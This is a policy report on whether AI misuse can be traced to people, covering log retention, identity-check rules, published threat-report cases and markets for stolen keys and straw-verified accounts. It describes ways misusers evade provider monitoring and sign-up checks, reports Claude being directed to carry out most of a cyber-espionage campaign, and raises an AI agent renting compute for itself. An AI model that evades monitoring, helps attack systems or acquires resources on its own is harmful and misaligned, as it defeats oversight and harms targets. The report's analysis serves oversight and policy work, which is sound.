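The two Google periods come from Ansari, who examined the company's documents in May 2026. The 60-day tier covers designated models that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes, including Claude models that Google hosts. Google therefore keeps logs for a shorter time for some of the models that cause the most concern, though still twice as long as Anthropic's minimum.

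Zero data retention means the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. OpenAI offers this to approved business customers, who then become responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies. OpenAI still collects account details, billing information and usage statistics. The police could learn from these that a company had an account and used it heavily in March, but not what it asked. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer, for particular models, to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises written notice first, which is fair to innocent customers but would also alert a customer who is misusing the model.

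How much a retention period matters depends on how quickly a victim complains. Suppose the Leeds fraudster sent his messages at a steady rate for T days, and the police asked for the log D days after the last one. If the provider deletes each message after R days, the share that survives is

(R − D) / T,

or nothing if R is smaller than D, and never more than everything. Say the romance lasted 150 days and the request arrived 45 days after it ended. A provider with a 30-day log would have none of the messages. With 60 days it would have the last 10%, and with 90 days the last 30%. With 180 days it would have 90%. Since the fraudster probably asked for money near the end, even 10% might be enough, but going from 30 days to 45 in this case would achieve nothing.

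Deletion can be prevented in two ways, but both require somebody to act before the deletion date. A provider that notices the abuse itself can keep the evidence, and Anthropic exempts material under safety investigation from automatic deletion. American investigators can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. If the police already have the fraudster's name or email address, they may still find his account after the log has been deleted, but they won't be able to read what he wrote.

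### Why customers wanted shorter logs

In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models and began to hold every customer's prompts and answers for 30 days. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), the company said that the most sophisticated misuse was spread over many sessions and accounts, so software that examined each request and then deleted it would miss the pattern. Anthropic had also seen criminals use credentials stolen from businesses, and requests made with a stolen key can look ordinary one at a time.

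An OpenAI manager gave a similar example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user might ask in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or which security tools could detect it. Neither question is necessarily alarming on its own.

These arguments support keeping logs long enough to notice an attack. They don't establish how long the police might need the logs afterwards, and Anthropic didn't claim that 30 days was the right period even for detection. A government that wanted logs for tracing would have to justify a longer period separately.

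It would also face resistance from customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, hospitals and law firms said they couldn't put confidential material into a system that stored it with another company, and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models. Anthropic had predicted that the retention requirement would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt the same policy. They didn't adopt it, and in August OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised to keep zero retention available for its most advanced models. Anthropic changed course within two weeks. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offered eligible customers zero retention until the company could finish a replacement.

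A test version of the replacement appeared in November. The customer still has to keep 30 days of prompts and answers, but in its own cloud storage and under its own encryption keys. According to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, software run by the cloud service periodically scans this store for signs of an attack. If it finds any, the customer and Anthropic both get an alert. The customer can investigate, but Anthropic cannot see the conversations. OpenAI's version works similarly and gives OpenAI only the category and severity of the problem.

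Whether misuse can be traced depends largely on whether the customer is the victim or the culprit. If a thief steals a bank's API key and uses it to write phishing messages, the bank has the log and a strong reason to hand it over. But if the customer is a front company set up to commit the fraud, it holds both the evidence against itself and the decryption key needed to read it. The provider may be able to tell the police that something suspicious happened and when, but the police would have to get the details from the suspect.

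Neither system is meant for the public. OpenAI's excludes consumer ChatGPT plans, so a fraudster with an ordinary subscription could not use it to hide his messages from the company.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, resells other companies' AI models. Before customers can use certain models, including Claude Fable 5, they must let AWS retain their data and share it with the model's developer. This partly closes the reseller gap, because the developer can see suspicious text even though another company sold the access. With customer-held logs, however, the cloud company runs the monitoring on its own service and the data stays there, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). An investigator may then have to approach the developer, the cloud company and the customer to trace a single case of misuse.

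### Records that work on unsophisticated users

Ansari has tried to judge how well these records would stand up to people who want to evade them. His September 2026 survey rates twenty measures, including "authenticated account identity and request tracing", which means that the provider knows which account sent each request, keeps logs it can link to that customer, and can show those logs to a regulator. This is less than full KYC, because an account can be authenticated without anyone checking its holder's passport.

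He rates it as deployable now, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS all sell services that include it in some form. Because a deployable measure may not be effective, he also rates each measure against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user, and someone who modifies a model by further training.

Account records don't apply to developers or to people who modify models. Ansari considers account records adequate against deployers and users with low capability, partly effective against those with medium capability, and inadequate against those with high capability. The high-capability group includes states, which can run models on their own machines, and the most sophisticated criminal networks.

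The ratings against adversaries are one researcher's judgements. A second person checked a sample of the separate ratings for readiness and agreed exactly on five out of seven. Still, the pattern is plausible. Ansari rates measuring how much computing a model spends on reasoning as adequate against users at every level. An intelligence agency has to pay for the computing it uses like anyone else, but it can pay in a false name.

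So account records are most dependable against people who take few precautions, which includes plenty of criminals. But supporters of registration often justify it by the danger of a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, and Ansari expects the records to miss the people most capable of either.

### The rules already in force

China comes closest to requiring by law that users register for access to AI. Since January 2023, its rules on "deep synthesis", which cover software that generates text, images, sound or video, have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card number. Chinese phone companies must also register customers under their real names. Under separate rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that finds a user doing something illegal with its service must act, for instance by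 suspending the account. It must also keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. Since 2017, the country's Cybersecurity Law has required network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

Since September 2025, China has also required providers to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but a provider that supplies one must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

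These rules address three of the five steps in a trace. The hidden label helps the police match a file to a provider, the six-month rule preserves the log, and the identity check supplies a name. The rules are much weaker for text. The Leeds fraudster would paste his letters into a dating site's chat window, leaving any metadata behind. A screenshot of a labelled picture loses its metadata too. The rules also don't establish whether the registered person wrote the request.

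The EU has no equivalent. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on developers whose models took a very large amount of computing to train. Ansari notes that this threshold doesn't count the computing spent when people use the models. Developers above the threshold must report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to identify every user. It does require logs from "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be kept for at least six months. Those logs mainly record how the system operated, and a general chatbot isn't normally high-risk. The European Commission has also sought to delay the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 until as late as December 2027.

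Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, a company may keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. A provider that wanted to keep every user's conversations for five years, as American banks keep their customer records, would have to explain why that was necessary. Ansari argues that monitoring what people ask an AI system is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. He considers it unsettled whether existing privacy laws permit monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

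In the United States, a provider must hand over records when it receives a valid warrant, but it generally doesn't have to create them. Child sexual abuse material is an exception. Providers must report it when they find it, and since 2024 they have had to preserve what they report for a year. This is why OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible abuse, even for customers with zero retention. A narrow legal duty can therefore override a privacy promise without requiring a company to keep everyone's conversations.

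### Cloud customers and chatbot users

In January 2021, the White House ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The department's draft rule, published in January 2024, would have required the companies and their foreign resellers to verify those customers' identities and keep the details for two years after an account closed. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

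By the end of 2025, the department had not adopted the rule, and President Trump had revoked the 2023 order behind the reporting duty, though not the 2021 order behind the identity checks. Even if the rule took effect, it would mainly help to trace people who rent computers. Someone who ran an open-weight model on a rented American server might leave their name with the cloud company. This would close one of the larger gaps in a register of chatbot users, but only for foreigners, because the draft covered no one else.

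Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a narrower scheme with a different purpose. Cloud companies would identify any customer whose computing use passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The scheme was meant to show officials who was developing the most advanced models and to close a loophole in US export controls that let Chinese companies rent certain chips they couldn't buy.

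The threshold would count the total number of calculations, which a cloud company can estimate from its bills. The revoked 2023 order used a figure of 10²⁶ operations. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching that figure takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 30,000 chips running for more than three months. Few customers buy that much, so checking them thoroughly would be cheap and would not affect most other customers. A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting the work among several cloud companies, so Egan and Heim wanted the companies to cooperate.

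Their scheme would not reach the Leeds fraudster, because they explicitly excluded the computing used to run finished models. It would also miss the researchers who generated 40,000 toxins on a MacBook. It could reach a company that secretly trained a dangerous model, and a cloud provider could cut that customer off at any time, which nobody can do with chips already shipped. Egan and Heim also raised the possibility of an AI agent trying to rent computers for itself, and wanted providers to make sure that every customer was a legitimate legal entity.

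Ansari explains why this kind of check is hard to extend to people who only use AI. A company that trains a large model is a big, identifiable customer that commits to a long job, while users send vast numbers of small requests, many of them written by programs. Checking a cloud customer can involve a phone call and a contract, which would be excessive for a student who wants help with an essay.

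Two bills in Congress could lead companies to identify their users for other reasons. The Remote Access Security Act, a version of which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Cloud companies could hardly comply without knowing who their customers are. The GUARD Act, introduced in the Senate in October 2025 to protect children from chatbots, would require chatbot companies to give every user an account and verify the user's age by a more reliable method than asking for a birthday. A company could comply by checking passports, which would give it much of the information an access register needs. It could also use a method that confirms a user is over 18 without revealing their name, which would protect children just as well but give investigators almost no help in identifying the user.

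### Know your scientist

Strict registration is more promising for biological AI tools, because most people have no reason to use them. In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier scheme for systems that design proteins or genomes. They argue that software can't yet tell reliably whether a new protein is dangerous, so the company hosting the tool should also consider whether it trusts the user.

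Suppose a biologist wants to use such a tool to study mitochondria. In the first tier, she applies through her university, which confirms her identity and job, judges whether the project is legitimate, and vouches for her. The host decides which institutions to trust and keeps a record of whom it admitted. It also rejects people on government sanctions lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws.

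In the second tier, software compares the designs she produces with known pathogens. If one resembles a flu virus, the host can freeze the design, log her activity and ask her why. A colleague developing a flu vaccine would have a good answer, but she might not. In the third tier, the host looks for patterns over months, such as repeated flagged designs or use that doesn't fit the stated project. A person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

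The resulting record would be far more useful than a chatbot account's because it would contain a verified name, an employer, a stated purpose and the designs that raised concern. The police could compare a dangerous protein with the host's logs, and a match would lead them to a user whose colleagues could say what she had been working on.

The first tier is good at excluding strangers, but a scientist with a respectable job would pass it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a researcher at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Against someone like that, the scheme depends on the second and third tiers, which rely on screening software that Feldman and colleagues admit is imperfect. The scheme might still deter an insider, who would know that the host had his name and was recording his designs.

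Most of the inconvenience would fall on outsiders, such as small biotechnology firms and independent researchers, who would have to find an institution to sponsor them or perhaps pay a vetting company. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends tighter limits on access to riskier tools and gives weight to fair access as well as security. Feldman and colleagues would likewise ask less of people who use a small protein model than of people who want to design a whole genome.

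Feldman and colleagues say hosts could start immediately, without any new law. But researchers who can download an equally capable model don't need a university to vouch for them.

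## How has AI misuse been traced to people so far?

AI companies have traced misuse to thousands of accounts, but few of their published cases end with a named person. In most of them, the company noticed something wrong on its own service, so nobody had to match a suspicious message to an account. Its staff then worked out who was behind the account from what the user had typed, how they paid or where they connected from. Checked identity documents played no reported part in any of the eight cases below.

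Six of the cases come from threat reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe misuse they found and stopped. In the other two, a user discussed violence with ChatGPT.

| Case | What revealed the misuse | What linked it to an account | What linked the account to a person or group | Would a verified identity have mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI companies copy Claude's abilities | Huge numbers of similar prompts | The prompts themselves | Internet addresses, request data, shared payment methods | Yes, by making 24,000 accounts harder to open |
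| Hackers use Claude for espionage | Suspicious activity on Claude | The activity itself | Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group and named nobody | Probably not, since a state can supply documents |
| Chinese official keeps a diary in ChatGPT | The diary | The diary | The official's own account of the work | Perhaps, by keeping the official out |
| Malware author changes accounts | Requests for help with malware | One conversation in each account | Nothing beyond signs of a Russian speaker | Yes, if each account had needed a document |
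| Students in Hunan run a hacking operation | Anthropic's own investigation | The hacking work done with Claude | Details of their studies and careers | Perhaps, for the rest of the group |
| Russian propagandist in Bangui | A tip from outside researchers | Anthropic's internal review | The researchers' reporting and Anthropic's investigation | A little, but it wouldn't have revealed his employer |
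| Brazilian farmer accused of planning murder | His conversations with ChatGPT | The conversations themselves | Information that OpenAI gave the FBI | Only if he had used a false name |
| Tumbler Ridge school shooter | OpenAI's automated monitoring | The flagged conversations | OpenAI identified the shooter to police after the attack | Perhaps, by exposing a second account |

### Payment cards, job applications and a diary

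The largest of these cases involved distillation, training a weaker AI model on a stronger one's answers. Companies often do this with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

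Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that open accounts in bulk. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. A single prompt, such as an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, might look harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

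The names on the accounts did not identify the users, so Anthropic relied on other details. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. Anthropic then used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at the company. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff, and for MiniMax, the timing of the requests fit the company's published product plans.

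Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it argued in the same announcement for restricting sales of advanced chips to China. But it says other firms in the industry had seen the same users on their own platforms and confirmed some of its findings.

Being caught doesn't seem to have deterred the companies. All three appear again in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which attributes more than 12 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, compared with 150,000 in the February announcement. Moonshot's total rose from 3.4 million to over 23 million between May and July. The periods differ, and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the copying, but the companies had evidently not stopped. The same report accuses a fourth company, Alibaba, of collecting 151 million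 exchanges. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the accounts Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to other accounts.

Anthropic may run an identity check when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country where Claude isn't available. Like the Danish website registry, it can shut out a fake customer without tracing the account to the person behind it.

Some users identify themselves. Lyngaas (2026), in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT*, describes a Chinese law enforcement official who used ChatGPT to keep notes on a campaign against dissidents abroad. One entry described faking a dissident's death with an invented obituary and gravestone pictures. OpenAI's investigators looked for evidence outside ChatGPT and found that false rumours of the dissident's death had spread online in 2023. Most of the campaign's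 content came from other tools, so a search for text written by ChatGPT would have missed much of the operation.

The operators of another Chinese campaign uploaded a report that set out their objectives and their methods for evading detection. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) concluded that they probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments among its clients. They had used virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is connecting from, but these gave them little protection because the uploaded report described their work.

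Anthropic identified two members of a hacking group in the Chinese province of Hunan as computing undergraduates. It also knew that one had been an intern at a security company and was being interviewed for a hacking job at another. It doesn't explain how it found this out, but students often ask chatbots for help with coursework and job applications. If these students did so from the accounts they used for hacking, a register of names would have added little.

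In a case from France, somebody used Claude to write articles for about 70 websites that posed as independent local news outlets. Evidence on the public internet showed that the sites shared the same hosting and that their owner had registered all the addresses within ten weeks. Anthropic connected the sites to one Claude account and traced the operation to an advertising agency, LKM Company, but could not establish which of the agency's customers had paid for the articles. A verified name on the account might have led to the agency sooner, but Anthropic's records would still not have included the customers.

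The case in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, began when researchers who study Russia's Wagner mercenary group passed Anthropic information from their investigation of a local radio station. The company found an account producing scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents for the station, and the researchers independently confirmed who was involved. This is closer to the trace that police in Leeds would need, because it began with harm in the world and ended at an account. But the Leeds case would be harder to trace because the widower knows only a fictional woman and couldn't tell a company whom to look for, as the researchers did.

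### Accounts that led to nobody

The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts Used by Russian, Iranian, and Chinese Hacker Groups* (2025) reports that one malware author signed up with a temporary email address, asked for one small improvement to his program and then abandoned the account, repeating this with a new account for each improvement. OpenAI linked the accounts and judged that their user spoke Russian, but it didn't publicly identify him.

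Of the eight cases, identity checks at sign-up would probably have made the most difference in this one. Suppose he needed 30 conversations. With email addresses alone, he could open 30 accounts in an afternoon. If each account required a different passport, he would have to find 30 passports or put all his requests through a few accounts, where OpenAI could see more of the program at once. He might instead have bought somebody else's account or switched to an open-weight model.

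Sometimes a company learns what a user is doing but not who they are. A user in China asked Claude for help designing a weapon to intercept torpedoes and writing a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence industry. Anthropic thought the work was for a Chinese arms manufacturer but could not attribute it to a particular company or person. Checking the user's documents might have exposed the lie, but only if Anthropic had done so before the work was finished.

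The same investigation can trace some accounts and not others. In June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that were spreading Chinese propaganda about American technology policy. It connected one group to a private technology company but could not directly attribute the other, which was making cartoons about tariffs, according to HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026).

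OpenAI's October 2026 report traced a Russian operation much further but did not name the people in charge. The operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, and its local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. If one of those employees had opened a verified account for the think tank, the register would have listed the real name of someone who had been deceived.

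The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 was probably the most serious of the eight cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers directed Claude to attack organisations' computers. SecureWorld's news article *Anthropic* (2025) puts the number of targets at about 30 and reports that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the hackers belonged to a Chinese state-sponsored group. That was enough to warn the targets and inform the authorities, but a criminal court would need evidence against particular people.

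A group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones shows another limit of checks at sign-up. They opened nine Claude accounts months before the drone project began and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Their documents might have revealed that they were in Russia, where Claude isn't available, but nothing about them at sign-up would have revealed the drone project.

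### Chat logs as evidence

Few of the cases in the threat reports are known to have reached a court. In the criminal cases that have become public, some chat logs led the police to a person they weren't looking for, while others added to the evidence against someone they already suspected.

A case in Brazil began with chat logs, in which a 36-year-old farmer in the state of Espírito Santo had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT his plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Police arrested the farmer, who spent 54 days in custody before his release in August 2026 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

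The farmer denies the accusations. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's answers. If that is true, the complaint is reasonable, because a court would need both sides of the conversation to tell whether a man writing about killing was making a plan, writing a story or responding to something the chatbot had just suggested.

Chat logs added to the case over the Palisades fire, which destroyed much of a Los Angeles neighbourhood in January 2025. When prosecutors charged a man that October with starting the original blaze, they cited his ChatGPT history. He had allegedly asked for a picture of people fleeing a burning forest months before the blaze, and asked on the night itself whether someone is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. He had also phoned the emergency services that night, and investigators had location data from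 his phone, so they didn't need OpenAI to find him. The chats may still help them show what he was thinking.

In another case from 2025, American investigators tried to identify a man from his ChatGPT prompts. An undercover agent was talking online to the suspected administrator of a child abuse website, who mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. The investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the user who had entered those prompts. By then, however, they seem to have worked out who he was from what he had told the agent about his life.

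The investigators had the wording of the prompts, which were unusual, so OpenAI had something precise to search for. The police in Leeds would have only the love letters, not the prompts used to write them.

Logs can also contain lies. The Russians behind the fake think tank used ChatGPT to write reports on their own achievements, and sometimes asked it to find events they could falsely take credit for. OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports. An investigator who took them at face value would have blamed the operators for things they hadn't done. The Chinese official's entries became convincing only because investigators could match some of them to events outside ChatGPT.

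### The account that OpenAI had already banned

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teaching assistant at a local school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the school shooting suspect's account in June 2025, and its staff considered whether to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company's test at the time was whether there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The staff decided there was not, and OpenAI contacted the police only after the shooting.

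OpenAI had most of what a trace requires. It had noticed the conversations, knew which account they came from and still had information about the user to give to the police months later. Stricter registration would not have changed its decision not to alert the police. It is impossible to know whether a warning would have prevented the killings, but it would have concerned someone the police already knew from earlier mental health contacts.

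Registration might have helped with a second failure. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy disclosed that the shooter had used another ChatGPT account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI has a system to catch banned users who return, but it found this account only after the shooter's name became public. If both accounts had carried a verified name, the company could have compared the names automatically. It would then have had a second chance to review her conversations, unless she had switched to another company's chatbot.

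O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had changed its rules "several months ago" with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Its reviewers no longer expected a user to mention the target, means and timing of an attack before considering a report to the police. Under the new rules, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had made the changes, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

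The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the thresholds in its monitoring software. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out these promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police, and the premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. In September the province sued OpenAI in California over the same failure (Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026)).

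OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current procedure. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against a set of criteria. OpenAI tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. This test is much the same as in 2025, but OpenAI has changed how much a user has to reveal before it considers the test met, which depends heavily on the judgement of the people who apply it.

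OpenAI reported more than 200 users or conversations to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It says these reports are disrupting violent plots, but Rijo points out that it hasn't disclosed how many led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compares with earlier quarters. As evidence, OpenAI linked to news stories about the Brazilian farmer and a cyberstalking case in Florida. The farmer can't be part of that quarter's total if he spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, because the police would have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began.

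A lower threshold will catch more people who are planning violence, but it will also send the police to the homes of more people who aren't. Without figures on what the police found, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new threshold is better than the old one. The company has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

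### How often do governments ask?

Governments also come to OpenAI with requests of their own. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the numbers for January to June 2026.

| Type of request or report | Number |
|---|---|
| Government requests for data other than content | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency government requests | 28 |
| OpenAI's reports to the US clearing house for child abuse material | 126,597 |

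Governments made 794 requests for user data, or about 30 a week. They asked for non-content data, which can include a name or an email address, more than four times as often as for content, such as a user's conversations. They may therefore often have wanted to know who held an account rather than what its user had written, and an access register would improve information about account holders. But the totals don't show whether the police were looking for an unknown offender or confirming that an account belonged to someone they already suspected.

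OpenAI sent about 160 reports to the child abuse clearing house for every government request it received. The law requires these reports, and software can recognise known abuse images automatically. There is no comparable list of known scams to check messages against, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how many cases of fraud or hacking a company could trace.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports about possible violence in three months, when governments had been sending it about 400 requests a quarter. A debate about registration that covers only what the police can demand would leave out a large part of what they receive.

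### The cases nobody caught

These cases can't show how often tracing succeeds, because the companies can publish only the misuse they have found. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September report "aren’t typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

Even a larger sample doesn't show what share of misuse is caught. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It would have caught 83% of the accounts misusing Claude in this way if there were 1,000 of them, but fewer than 1% if there were 100,000, and we can't tell from the number of bans which is closer to the truth. The 832 are also accounts rather than people, and one person may have opened dozens.

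The selection of published cases probably makes tracing look easier than it is. An official who keeps a diary of his crimes in ChatGPT is much more likely to appear in a threat report than one who asks a few careful questions and leaves. The selection may also make identity checks look less useful than they are. Companies tend to publish the cases they managed to explain, where they had enough other evidence not to need a verified name. Investigations that failed because they lacked a name would mostly have gone unpublished.

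An AI company could get a better estimate by staging misuse. It could hire 200 testers to imitate fraudsters, with half registering with only an email address and half verifying their identities. Investigators who didn't know about the test would then try to find them. For each group, the company could count how many testers the investigators noticed, how many accounts they connected and how many people they correctly identified. It could also have the investigators start with only a message received by a pretend victim, as the police in Leeds would have to.

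## When does the record name the wrong person or nobody?

An access record names the wrong person when somebody uses a stolen, bought or borrowed credential. It names nobody useful when the user gets access through a reseller, or when an AI agent does harm that no customer asked for. Nobody has measured how much AI misuse happens in these ways, but there is good evidence that using another person's name sometimes costs less than a subscription in one's own.

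### Somebody else's key

If a thief copies a company's API key, the provider logs the thief's requests under the company's name. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google's security researchers investigated several such thefts that year. In one case, a criminal sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

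The person who uses a stolen key is often not the person who stole it. Some groups steal keys, while others run services that pool the keys and sell access to them. One service charges about $60 a month for what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's researchers think the service can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys.

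Pooling also scatters the evidence. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes a service that used 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. Operators of such services spread requests across many keys so that no victim notices an alarming bill. An investigator might therefore find one offender's requests divided among the logs of dozens of innocent customers.

The owner of a stolen key can also look like an attacker. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that a seller on a criminal forum offers an automated hacking tool that runs on other people's OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. If someone used it against a hospital, the provider's log would show the key's owner searching the hospital's network for weaknesses.

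Decoy computers that researchers set up to attract intruders recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. This is the closest thing to a measure of frequency, but many of the attackers were looking for AI servers that had no password, and the count doesn't show how often they succeeded against real companies.

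### Whose names did Microsoft have?

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025).

Microsoft already had much of what an access register would contain, but its records named the companies whose keys had been stolen. Customers of Azure, its cloud service, had to give an accurate name, location and contact details, and to meet eligibility criteria before they could use OpenAI's models there. Microsoft normally stored their prompts and images for up to 30 days.

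Microsoft blamed a network it calls Storm-2139. Some members wrote software for using the stolen keys, others supplied access, and users made thousands of harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. In December 2024, the company sued ten people in a Virginia court without knowing who they were. It could identify them only by the websites and tools they used, CyberScoop reported.

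The lawsuit helped reveal the names. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and the legal papers became public in January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members then began speculating about the defendants in chat channels the company was monitoring. One post included a joke that a developer known as "Fiz" had leaked his real first name on code-sharing websites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other.

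In February 2025, Microsoft named four people, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal cases. In its complaint, Microsoft attributed the identifications to "investigation and discovery" (discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence), but it didn't explain how it identified each person. No court had yet tested the complaint's allegations.

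Microsoft accused all four of building the tools or supplying the access. The complaint describes seven other defendants as users but doesn't name them. It identifies four by their online aliases and three only by the country where they seemed to live. An access register is supposed to identify the people who typed the requests, and in this case they were the hardest to name.

Microsoft presumably used the customer records to work out which companies to warn. But more thorough identity checks on those companies would have made no difference, because Microsoft already knew who they were.

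### A dollar for a verified account

Instead of stealing an account, a criminal can have someone else open one for him. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old Indonesian who answered an advertisement on X in November 2026. Strangers in a group chat gave her an email address and a payment card, and she used them to open a Claude account and buy a subscription. She earned 16,000 rupiah, about a dollar, and never learned who would use the account.

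A university student told Cheng that she had recruited about 20 people for similar work. Some of them had to pass a face check, and the job ended if they failed. The check evidently stopped some accounts, but it can't stop a person who willingly signs up for someone else, because the face and documents are genuine. This kind of sign-up is a straw purchase. Someone who buys a gun for another person usually knows who asked for it, but the Indonesian woman could give the police only some usernames and a chat history.

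A similar trade exists in Russia, where stand-ins use documents from other former Soviet countries. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) puts the price at 4,000 to 5,000 roubles, though Life.ru is a tabloid repeating a Telegram channel.

The best price data are for text-message checks. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* followed sellers who use banks of SIM cards to pass these checks for more than 500 websites and apps. The sellers keep millions of verifications in stock for Britain and the United States. The researchers' attempts to verify fake American Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another.

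| What someone pays for | Check that has to be passed | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Verification with a British phone number | Text message | $0.10 |
| Verification with an American phone number | Text message | $0.26 |
| Verification with a Japanese phone number | Text message | $4.93 |
| An Indonesian to open a Claude account | Sign-up, sometimes with a face check | About $3, including the recruiter's share |
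| A stand-in to verify a Claude account in Russia | Identity document | 4,000–5,000 roubles (tens of dollars) |
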